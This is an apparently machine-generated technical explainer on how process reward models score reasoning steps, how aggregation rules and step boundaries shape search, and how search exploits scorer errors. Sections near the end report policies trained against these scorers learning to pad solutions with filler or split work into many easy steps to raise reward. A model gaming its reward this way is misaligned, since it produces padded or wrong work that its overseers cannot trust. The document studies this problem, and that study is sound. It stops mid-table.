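# How step score aggregation and step boundaries affect the exploitation of process reward models by search

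## Step scores, search and what exploitation means

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers have used PRMs mostly on mathematics, where one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. An ordinary language model, called the policy, writes the solutions. A search procedure has the policy write many full or partial solutions and uses the PRM's scores to decide which ones to keep.

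The simpler alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. A PRM gives search more information by scoring each step, but it also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the step scores into a single score, and a segmentation rule, which determines where each step ends.

### One problem, four scores

In a small example problem, pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5. Maya buys 4 pens and 2 notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? Here is a correct solution with invented step scores.

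| Step | Text | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 0.98 |
| 2 | The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars. | 0.95 |
| 3 | Together they cost 12 + 10 = 22 dollars. | 0.90 |
| 4 | The change is 50 − 22 = 28 dollars. | 0.96 |

The input at step 3 is the problem and the first three steps, and the output is the single number 0.90. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score for step t as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1:t)). Here x is the problem, s_1:t is the solution up to step t, f is the network's raw output, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A step's score therefore depends on the problem and all the steps so far, but not on later steps.

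The meaning of the 0.90 depends on the labels in the PRM's training data. For a correctness label, a person or a judging model reads the step and marks it right or wrong. For a Monte Carlo label, a language model finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program counts how often the completions reach the known answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to supply correctness labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated Monte Carlo labeling with eight completions per step. Their "soft" label is the fraction of completions that succeed, and their "hard" label is 1 if any of them does.

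A careful reader's label and a Monte Carlo label can differ. Suppose step 3 had said 12 + 10 = 24. The reader would mark it wrong. But if just one of the eight completions redoes the sum and reaches 28, the soft label is 1/8 and the hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the correctness of the current step from a Monte Carlo estimate, which predicts future success.

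Each step in the example ends at a line break, which is the usual practice. Segmentation rules either split the text at a fixed marker, such as a newline or a blank line, or use a model to choose the boundaries. AdaptiveStep, for example, splits according to the model's confidence.

### From step scores to one total

Write r₁, r₂, …, r_T for the scores of a solution with T steps. Four aggregation rules cover most of the literature.

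| Aggregation rule | Formula | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r₁, r₂, …, r_T) | 0.90 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T | 0.80 |
| Last step | r_T | 0.96 |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T | 0.95 |

There is no agreed default for combining step scores. Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the minimum. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, used the last step's score because it worked best among the rules they tried. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared the minimum, the last step and the mean.

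### Three ways to search

In best-of-N, the policy generates N complete solutions, the PRM scores their steps, the aggregation rule combines each solution's step scores into one score, and the search returns the solution with the highest score. N is the budget, the number of samples or beams the search may use per problem. Snell and colleagues used budgets of up to 256, while Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions per problem.

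Weighted voting starts from the same N solutions but groups them by final answer. It adds up the totals within each group and returns the answer with the largest sum. Suppose four attempts at Maya's problem come out like this:

- 28 dollars, total 0.90
- 28 dollars, total 0.70
- 26 dollars, total 0.93
- 38 dollars, total 0.20

Best-of-4 returns 26, which is wrong. Weighted voting returns 28, because 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60 beats 0.93.

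Beam search does not wait for complete solutions. Snell and colleagues describe it with N beams and a width M. With N = 16 and M = 4 it runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The PRM scores each one.
3. The search keeps the best 4 (that is, N/M) and throws away the other 12.
4. The policy writes 4 possible next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
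5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit, which Snell and colleagues set at 40 rounds.

The search then has a set of finished solutions and still has to pick an answer. Snell and colleagues used weighted voting for that.

Step scores rank finished solutions, and in beam search they also prune unfinished ones. The pipeline in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 open reproduction of this line of work, does both. In best-of-N, the PRM only ranks the candidates and has no influence on what the policy writes. In beam search, as Liu and colleagues point out, the scores also shape the search, and a good partial solution pruned in round two is not recovered. Best-of-N and beam search are two settings of one parameter, the amount of text the policy writes between checks. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient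 Test-Time Scaling* (2025) builds a single algorithm that covers both and varies this amount.

Pruning also requires an overall score for each unfinished solution. Hugging Face used the score of the newest step, which applies the last-step rule before the solution is complete. A search can use different rules for pruning and for the final ranking.

### Where PRM-guided search is in use

Mathematics is still the main test domain, though Zheng and colleagues also list applications in code, text, multimodal reasoning, robotics and software agents. New search methods keep appearing, such as the PRM-guided tree search in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026).

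*ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a ready-made service that sits between an application and its language model and runs best-of-N or beam search, with a PRM as one choice of scorer. In its tests, PRMs gave the best results on mathematics, but on code they did not consistently beat confidence measures that take little compute. In a test on writing programs for graphics processors, PRM-guided best-of-N raised the share of correct programs from 26% to 30%.

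Beam search needs a model provider that lets the caller resume from a half-written solution, so for fully closed models ThinkBooster falls back on methods such as best-of-N and majority voting. According to the same work, step boundaries are also hard to find reliably in the long, unstructured "thinking" text that current reasoning models produce.

### Ordinary error and exploitation

Every PRM makes ordinary errors, meaning that it gives wrong scores to some of the solutions the policy happens to write. The rate of these errors depends on the PRM and on the policy's typical output, and it is the same whether a search scores 4 independent samples or 4,000.

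Exploitation happens when search selects a wrong solution because those errors inflate its total score. Search keeps whatever has the highest total, so it favors such solutions. As the search budget grows, the winning total keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls. This can happen without anyone intending it and without further training of the policy.

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher total score than every right one. The chance that N independent samples include at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.999^N. With the same PRM, that chance is about 0.4% for 4 samples and 23% for 256.

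More samples also make it more likely that at least one solution is correct, so the two effects oppose each other. Suppose the policy solves the problem 1 time in 10, and the PRM ranks every correct solution above all wrong ones except the misleading ones. Best-of-N then succeeds when the sample contains at least one correct solution and no misleading one, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

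| Samples | At least one right solution | At least one misleading solution | Best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 16 | 81% | 1.6% | 80% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 6% | 94% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 23% | 77% |
| 1,860 | nearly 100% | 84% | 16% |

An evaluation that stopped at 64 samples would show nothing but steady gains. (Weighted voting would do much better in this toy case, since at 256 samples some 26 right solutions would outvote a single misleading one. It helps far less when many candidates make the same mistake and so share a wrong answer.)

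Real PRMs have a spread of small errors as well as rare large ones, and small errors are enough. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model each score as true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate out of n is right, and its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. The right candidate gets one draw of noise. The wrong ones get n − 1 draws, and only the luckiest of them matters. For large n, that luck is worth about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Search stops being a safe bet once this bonus exceeds Δ, which happens at roughly

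n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is below 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, about 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ, and about 91 when Δ is 3 times σ. So a modest improvement in the scorer lets search use many more candidates.

The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. It is pessimistic by design because it assumes that only one candidate is right, and in experiments by Dalal and colleagues, PRM-guided search was still improving at 16 candidates per round, the widest setting they tried. The formula may be optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that noise averages out to zero, whereas a PRM may consistently overrate some kinds of step, such as confident restatements.

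Early experiments showed the effect even in plain best-of-N. On the easiest fifth of their test problems, Lightman and colleagues saw the accuracy of their ORM fall slightly as the number of samples grew, while their PRM held steady on the same samples. Step scores did not always prevent exploitation, however. Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on the same human labels, used it with a different policy, and found it easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They guessed that the labelled solutions, which came from GPT-4, differed too much from those their own policy generated.

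Exploitation also differs from general overconfidence. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that PRM scores often overstate the chance of reaching the right answer, especially with weaker policies and on harder problems. They note that this need not hurt a ranking, since scores that are all too high can still be in the right order. That holds when each candidate is ranked on one score, but it can fail when a search multiplies, averages or sums scores, because the result then depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

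The "1 in 1,000" rate above is for total scores, so it depends on the aggregation rule and the step boundaries as well as the PRM. For example, a wrong solution to Maya's problem with step scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.97 beats the right solution under the last-step rule, 0.97 to 0.96, but loses clearly under the minimum, the product or the mean. Moving the step boundaries can also change the totals, because the PRM then produces a different list of scores for the same text.

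## The product and the minimum: which wrong solutions they let through

Under both the product and the minimum, a single low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Step scores never exceed 1, so later steps cannot raise the solution's score under either rule. The product also falls a little with every step scored slightly below 1, while the minimum depends only on the lowest step score.

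### The reasoning behind each rule

When Lightman and colleagues read the product as the probability that every step is right, they rely on what is ordinary arithmetic for independent events. If one step is right with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, both are right with probability 0.72. But steps in a solution are not independent, because a wrong sum in step 3 usually makes step 4 wrong too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, therefore justify the product with the chain rule of probability:

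P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step T right, given all earlier steps right)

This version does not require steps to be independent, but each score must be the probability that a step is right *given that everything before it is right*. PRM800K, the dataset of human labels used to train the PRM of Lightman and colleagues, suits this reading because its training labels stop at the first wrong step. The PRM therefore learns only from steps that follow a correct beginning. In a search, it also has to score steps that follow an error it has missed, and its training data contained no such steps.

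The product and the minimum also require scores that measure whether the current step is correct, so Zhang and colleagues advise against using either with Monte Carlo scores.

The minimum scores a solution by its least certain step. A solution cannot be more likely to be entirely right than that step, so the minimum is an upper limit on the probability that the product estimates. If the scores for Maya's problem (0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.96) are each step's own chance of being right, the chance that all four are right could be from 0.79, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.90, if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is. The product, 0.80, is near the bottom of that range, and the minimum is the top.

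A perfect PRM would score every right step 1 and every wrong step 0, so the product and the minimum would agree on every solution. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) makes this point formally. The choice between the two rules matters only because real PRMs make mistakes.

### A near tie in accuracy

Lightman and colleagues compared the two rules in an appendix, choosing among 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. Their labelers could mark a step as neutral, for example if it was technically valid but misleading, so they tested each rule with neutral steps counted as right and then as wrong.

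| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The product leads the minimum by three problems in the first row and trails it by two in the second. With 500 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is nearly 2 percentage points, so these differences don't show that either method is better. Lightman and colleagues used the best of the four combinations and noted that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

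Feng and colleagues found much the same with smaller models. Using a PRM trained on PRM800K, they got the best overall results with the minimum, and the product was comparably good. Both rules are still in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of PRMs trained as right-or-wrong classifiers and takes the minimum for PRMs that output other kinds of number.

Two rules can have similar accuracy and still choose different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which removes the direct effect of length by taking the T-th root of the product for a solution with T steps. With a PRM from the Qwen family and 32 candidates per problem, the two rules chose different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems but got nearly the same number right, 372 and 369.

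### The length effect

A ten-step solution that scores 0.95 at every step has a product of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, while a four-step solution that scores 0.90 at every step has a product of 0.90⁴ = 0.66. The product therefore ranks the shorter solution higher, even though each of its steps scores lower. The minimum ranks the longer one higher, 0.95 to 0.90. To match the four-step solution's product, the ten-step solution would need to score about 0.959 at every step, and a twenty-step solution about 0.979.

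If the scores are accurate probabilities, the product correctly ranks ten steps at 95% below four at 90%, because the longer solution is more likely to contain an error. But if a PRM tends to give 0.95 to routine steps that are almost certainly correct, the product penalizes long solutions too heavily, because each step lowers the score further.

Feng and colleagues describe the minimum as insensitive to the number of steps. That is true if all the scores are equal, but real scores vary, and a longer solution is more likely to include a low one by chance. Suppose a PRM gives a correct step 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.70 the rest of the time, at random. The totals for solutions with no errors are then as follows.

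| Steps, all right | Chance of at least one 0.70 | Average minimum | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The minimum drifts down too, only more slowly, and here it can never fall below 0.70. The product keeps shrinking toward zero.

Leaving out a step has the opposite effect. Zheng gives the example of a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, whether or not the argument needed that step. Deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product if the other scores don't change. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest, but that is the step whose deletion raises either score the most.

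In practice, deleting a step also changes the other scores, because the PRM is scoring a different text. To account for this, Zheng took one of 32 candidates for each problem, deleted a single reasoning step, had the PRM rescore the shortened copy, and replaced another candidate with it. He then checked whether the selected solution changed. Across seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, the selection changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by 10.1 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.9 to 11.3).

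The effect was much smaller for the Qwen PRM. Where Zheng could rule out that the replacement had simply removed the previous winner, the selected solution changed on 17 of 302 competition problems under the product and on 11 under the geometric mean. The scoring models were also somewhat sensitive to missing logic, since deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one. Because the edits left the final answer in place, a switch means that search chose a solution with a gap in it, but not necessarily one with a wrong answer.

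### Which wrong solutions survive

The product and the minimum fail on different mixtures of scores. The invented examples below use each rule to choose between a wrong solution and a right one.

| Choice | Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, one suspicious step | five at 0.99, one at 0.60 | **0.57** | 0.60 |
| A | Right, but long | twelve at 0.95 | 0.54 | **0.95** |
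| B | Wrong, doubtful throughout | eight at 0.75 | 0.10 | **0.75** |
| B | Right, one unlucky score | seven at 0.97, one at 0.70 | **0.57** | 0.70 |

In choice A, the PRM gives the error a somewhat low score, but the product still selects the wrong solution because it is short. In choice B, the minimum selects a wrong solution with fairly low scores at every step, because none of them is quite as low as the one bad score in the right solution.

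Neither rule helps if the PRM gives the wrong step a high score. Suppose that the PRM either passes each step with a score of 1 or rejects it with a score of 0, and that a solution survives if all its steps pass. The product and the minimum are then the same rule. Suppose also that the PRM passes each wrong step with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If we ignore the right steps, a solution survives with probability 0.2 if it has one error, 0.2² = 0.04 if it has two, and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it has three.

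So even if the policy writes solutions with one, two and three errors equally often, 81% of the wrong solutions that survive have just one. Search under either rule filters out most solutions with several errors and leaves mainly those with a single error that the PRM misses.

Lightman and colleagues give examples of wrong solutions that fooled their large PRM. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts only five ways for Bob to return a ball of the same color, although he now has two balls of that color to choose from. The remaining steps follow correctly from the miscount and give 1/6 instead of 1/3. In another example, the solution subtracts 12x from only one side of an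 equation, then subtracts 12x again, and gets 2 instead of 5. The examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common this pattern is.

Whether the steps after such an error expose it depends on what the PRM checks. If it compared every step with the original problem, an error at step 3 of 10 could make all eight steps from 3 to 10 look wrong, and the chance of missing all eight would be 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million. If it checks only whether each step follows from the one before, the later steps are valid and the PRM can catch the error only at step 3.

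Some verifiers work in the second way by design. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo et al., 2025) prompts a language model to judge each step by focusing solely on the transition from the previous step. Trained PRMs can behave like this too. In case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a PRM trained to rank steps against one another could give high scores after a fatal error, while the scores from the paper's proposed PRM dropped at the error and stayed low.

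### Right solutions that fail the test

A PRM also rejects some correct steps. If it rejects 5% of them, again independently, it accepts a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, a correct twenty-step solution with probability 36%, and a correct forty-step solution with probability 13%.

A four-step solution with one error survives with probability 0.95³ × 0.2 = 17%. A correct solution of 35 steps or more is less likely to survive than this short wrong one. On problems that need long arguments, search can therefore favor shortcuts simply because they have fewer steps for the PRM to reject.

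Among solutions of equal length, a right one is 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75 times as likely to survive as one with a single error, whether both have 5 steps or 50. But if the policy solves the problem 1 time in 10 and its other attempts each contain one error, only about 35% of the survivors are right. If best-of-N chose at random among the survivors, its accuracy would rise from 10% toward 35% as the budget grew, then level off.

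The rates of 20% and 5% are invented, and some real verifiers do worse. Ye and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family as a judge on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 11.2% were wrong. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, 77.4% of its verdicts were correct, and its F1 score for finding errors was 0.40. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong.) These figures imply that the judge missed about a third of the wrong steps and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. At that rate, it would accept all the steps of a correct eight-step solution only about 15% of the time. Without written reasoning, it rejected only about 11% of the right steps but missed about 61% of the wrong ones. This was a general model following a prompt, so a PRM trained to judge steps may well do better.

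### Are the errors independent?

These calculations assume that the PRM's errors are independent and equally likely at every step. But each score depends on all the earlier text, so an error at step 2 can carry over to step 5. Some problems are also harder to judge than others.

*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its verdicts with the human labels. In the first fifth of a solution, the model's pass rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than the human rate. In the last fifth, the model passed only 59.9% of steps, while people passed 92.1%, so it must have rejected at least 35% of the steps people passed. The gap was largest on late restatements, where the model's pass rate was 43.9 points below the human rate.

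GPT-5-mini's mistakes also clustered by problem. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues accounted for this in their regressions, the standard errors roughly tripled. GPT-5-mini is a prompted judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, so the effects may differ in size for trained PRMs. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a constant, independent error rate.

The earlier results change a good deal if the PRM's misses cluster on certain problems. Suppose the PRM misses every error on one problem in ten, perhaps because it handles the topic poorly, and misses one error in nine on the rest. The overall miss rate is still 0.2, but a solution with three errors now survives with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10%, instead of 0.8%. On the problems where the PRM misses every error, even solutions with many errors get through, and a larger search budget only produces more of them.

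Clustering helps correct solutions. If the PRM never rejects a correct step on half of the problems and rejects 10% of them on the other half, the average rejection rate is still 5%, but a correct twenty-step solution survives 56% of the time instead of 36%. Assuming that errors are independent therefore overstates both how many sloppy solutions are filtered out and how many long correct ones are lost on average.

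### Evidence from 14 subject areas

Lee and colleagues studied how step-score errors build up over long solutions, both in theory and by experiment. Their theory concerns the product. Let û_t be the PRM's score for step t and u_t the true conditional probability that the step is right. The error in the logarithm of the total is then a sum over the steps:

Δ = (log û₁ − log u₁) + … + (log û_T − log u_T)

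They assume that the random part of each term has a variance of at least σ², and that errors at different steps do not cancel out too much (a constant γ limits the cancellation). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances, so the expected squared error is at least

(σ² − 2γ) × T.

The variance of the error in the product's logarithm grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step's log score has a typical error of σ = 0.1 and the errors don't tend to cancel, the typical error in the product's logarithm is at least 0.2 after 4 steps and 0.4 after 16. An error of 0.4 means the product is off by a factor of about 1.5. The errors need not be independent, and the variance grows faster if they tend to go in the same direction.

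Lee and colleagues derive a limit for ORMs that does not depend on solution length. But the derivation assumes that the variance of an ORM's random error is bounded however long the solution is, so any evidence that ORMs cope better with long solutions has to come from the experiments, not the theory.

Lee and colleagues compared four verifiers: an ORM and a PRM that output a score directly, and an ORM and a PRM that first write a critique. Within each test, the direct scorers and the critique writers started from the same base models. For mathematics, the verifiers were trained on PRM800K and tested on *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in solutions, and on best-of-16 selection. The wider test used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. Its training data had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, with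 step labels from a 70-billion-parameter language model. Its test set had 2,063 questions, with about 120 solutions each.

In mathematics, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, in line with earlier work. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally well, the critique-writing ORM was the best overall, and the critique-writing PRM was not competitive. As the number of steps rose, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

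Lee and colleagues then compared the average solution length in each subject with the gain that each verifier brought over majority voting.

| Verifier | Correlation between length and gain |
|---|---|
| Direct PRM | −0.058 |
| Critique-writing PRM | −0.608 |
| Direct ORM | 0.316 |
| Critique-writing ORM | 0.399 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance. Only the critique-writing PRM's correlation does, and the direct PRM's is practically zero. The critique-writing PRM was also handicapped by its training data, which lost many long solutions because Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the step labels.

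The experiments don't directly test the theorem either, because the theorem is about the product, whereas the direct PRM in the experiments used the minimum, following *VersaPRM* (2025), the source of the multi-subject data. The drop in accuracy on long solutions is consistent with the false-rejection argument, which applies to both rules. But the subjects outside mathematics also had machine-made labels, and the direct PRM was highly sensitive to label errors when Lee and colleagues added them in mathematics. Length probably explains part of the drop, but we cannot tell from the study how much.

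Some of the rejected solutions contained a real error but still reached the right answer. Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of solutions in ProcessBench did this, either by correcting the error or by luck. PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions, and moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model to a 7-billion-parameter one made the PRMs worse and the ORMs better. A PRM is right to give the erroneous step a low score, but under the product or the minimum, correcting the error later cannot bring the solution's score back up.

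## The last step and the mean: how a poor solution can recover its score

Later steps can make up for a low step score under the last-step rule and the mean, but not under the product or the minimum. This helps solutions that correct an earlier mistake, but it also helps solutions that leave the mistake in place and then add easy, confident or empty steps that score highly.

### What the last score measures

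The last-step rule makes most sense when the PRM predicts eventual success, as a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels does. In the earlier solution to Maya's problem, step 3 contains the error 12 + 10 = 24, and one completion in eight corrects it. The table compares how a perfect judge of single steps and a perfect predictor of success would score two possible versions of step 4.

| Step | Text | Does this step follow? | Chance of success from here |
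|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 12 dollars. | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The notebooks cost 10 dollars. | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Together they cost 12 + 10 = 24 dollars. | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4, uncorrected | The change is 50 − 24 = 26 dollars. | 1 | 0 |
| 4, corrected | The sum should be 22, so the change is 28 dollars. | 1 | 1 |

The uncorrected step 4 follows from step 3, so a last-step rule applied to the judge's scores would give a wrong solution full marks. The predictor's last score is 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one, but taking the minimum of its scores would give the corrected solution only 1/8.

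This is the reasoning behind the advice of Zhang and colleagues against the product and the minimum for Monte Carlo scores: the final estimate already takes in the whole solution, and the estimates at different steps depend on each other. A little algebra shows what goes wrong with the product. If v_t is the chance of success after step t, then

v_T = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁) × (v₃ / v₂) × … × (v_T / v_(T−1)).

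Each ratio measures how much one step changed the chance of success, and the product of the ratios is the last score. Multiplying the scores instead counts the same uncertainty again at every step. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time from each of three sound opening steps, the product of the scores is 0.3³ = 0.027, even though the chance of success is still 30%.

Some researchers now choose the aggregation rule to suit the PRM. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which locates the first error.

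### A PRM that does the work of an ORM

Once a solution has stated its final answer, there is nothing left to complete, so the Monte Carlo label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ORM trains on this same label. Under the last-step rule, the PRM therefore acts as an ORM, giving the whole solution a single score. In best-of-N, the search ignores all the other step scores.

Snell and colleagues noticed this about their own system. Their PRM nevertheless beat an ORM built on the same language model, and the gap grew with the number of samples. They suggested that training on every step may give the model a better internal representation of a solution, which improves the last score even if search uses only that score. They left testing this idea to later work.

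A PRM can behave more like an ORM even when the search uses the minimum step score. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and checked which step each PRM scored lowest. For four open PRMs, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In those cases, the minimum and the last-step rule give the same total. The share was much lower for the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released. They blame tuning PRMs for best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on final answers. But a good predictor of success should also produce some of this effect, because a wrong solution's chance of success is lowest once the wrong answer is written.

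The last-step rule uses only the final step's score. A solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.92 therefore gets a total of 0.92, the same as one that scores 0.92 at every step. The first solution's minimum is 0.10, its product is 0.03 and its mean is 0.59.

This means search only needs to find a high-scoring closing line. Suppose a wrong solution already contains a step scored 0.10, and one in 20 closing lines scores above 0.90. If search tries 16 closing lines, the chance that at least one scores above 0.90 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If the solution's score is instead the minimum of its step scores, no closing line can raise it above 0.10.

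### How the mean dilutes a bad step

The mean counts every score, but the weight of each one shrinks as the solution gets longer. If one step scores b and the other T − 1 steps score g, the mean is

g − (g − b) / T.

With g = 0.95 and b = 0.10, the totals are as follows.

| Steps | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.91 |
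| 40 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.93 |

From 18 steps upward, this solution beats one whose steps all score 0.90.

Adding a step with score s to a solution with T steps and mean m changes the mean to m + (s − m) / (T + 1). Any step that scores above the current mean therefore raises it, even if the step contributes nothing to the solution, and the increase is largest for solutions with a low mean. As more filler steps with score s are added, the mean of any solution approaches s.

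Take the wrong solution to Maya's problem with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.97. Its mean is 0.80, against 0.95 for the right solution. Fourteen extra steps at 0.99 would put it narrowly ahead. (If both solutions had the same extra steps, the gap would shrink but the order would stay the same, so padding changes the winner only when some candidates have more of it than others.)

A PRM that checks correctness has no basis for marking down a true statement that repeats an earlier one. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes the effect of this in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The scorer checked whether each sentence of the reasoning was faithful to a given text, and the policy learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information.

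Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that includes an average over steps:

0.4 × (k / n) + 0.6 × y.

Here k is the number of steps the PRM marks correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is the PRM's verdict on the whole solution, either 1 or 0. The policy learned to split easy work into many small steps. With four correct steps and one wrong step, the first term is 0.32. If the policy spreads the same correct work over 19 steps, the term rises to 0.38.

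Both results come from training, which can make a policy pad more and more, whereas search with a fixed policy can only select padding that the policy already produces. The benefit of padding also depends on the PRM. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five families of PRMs on several kinds of edit, including adding redundant restatements and checks, and found that the main weakness varied between models.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) includes a worse kind of average, which takes the mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the step score. A score of 0.99 then counts as 99 and a score of 0.90 as only 9, so a few steps with scores near 1 dominate the average. On this measure the right solution to Maya's problem gets 25.25 and the wrong one gets 25.19, because the wrong solution's score of 0.30 barely lowers its average.

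The ordinary mean has the advantage of tolerating a single false low score. In the previous section's two choices, where the product and the minimum each picked a wrong solution, the mean picks the right one, by 0.95 to 0.93 and by 0.94 to 0.75. In best-of-N tests, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but kept the minimum as its default on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

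### Filler in published solutions

Snell and colleagues published several solutions that their beam search found, with the PRM's score after every step. They trained the PRM on soft Monte Carlo labels from 16 completions per step, so its scores are predictions of success. A newline ends each step. One problem is to convert 42 baps into daps, given that 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps.

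| Steps | Content | Step scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One dap is 1.75 yaps, and one yap is 0.6 baps | 0.21, 0.32 |
| 3 | An announcement that these values can now go into the problem | 0.31 |
| 4–5 | 42 baps are 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.60, 0.87 |
| 6 | The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| 7–12 | Four closing phrases, a restatement and a blank step | 0.90 or 0.91 each |
| 13–15 | Blank steps | 0.64 each |

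The answer is complete at step 6, and the last nine steps add nothing. Snell and colleagues used only the last score, but the published scores can be used to calculate what each rule would have given at different stopping points.

| Solution ends after | Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Step 12 | 0.21 | 0.0055 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Step 15 | 0.21 | 0.0014 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

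The filler raises the mean the most. A rival solution with a mean of 0.60 would beat the six-step version and lose to the fifteen-step version, although both contain the same reasoning. The final blank steps lower the mean slightly, because their score of 0.64 is below the 0.72 the solution had reached by then.

The product falls to about a seventh of its earlier value, and the minimum stays at 0.21. But neither rule suits these scores. The minimum is the score of step 1, which is correct. That score is low because the PRM predicted that the policy would usually fail from there.

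The last score barely changes through the first six filler steps and then drops on the blank ones. That drop is a PRM error, since the solution had already given the right answer and blank steps could not make it wrong. In weighted voting, the error would reduce this solution's contribution to the answer 40 from 0.92 to 0.64. The last-step rule therefore penalizes the padding here only because of this error.

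A second example involves no such accident. The task is to solve 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361 = x, and the short way is to recognize the left side as (21 + 19)² = 1,600. The first three steps score 0.33, 0.49 and 0.56. Step 4 reaches 1,600 and scores 0.90. The solution then keeps restating that number until step 11, and these later steps score between 0.91 and 0.95, all higher than step 4.

| Solution ends after | Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
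|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0.33 | 0.081 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
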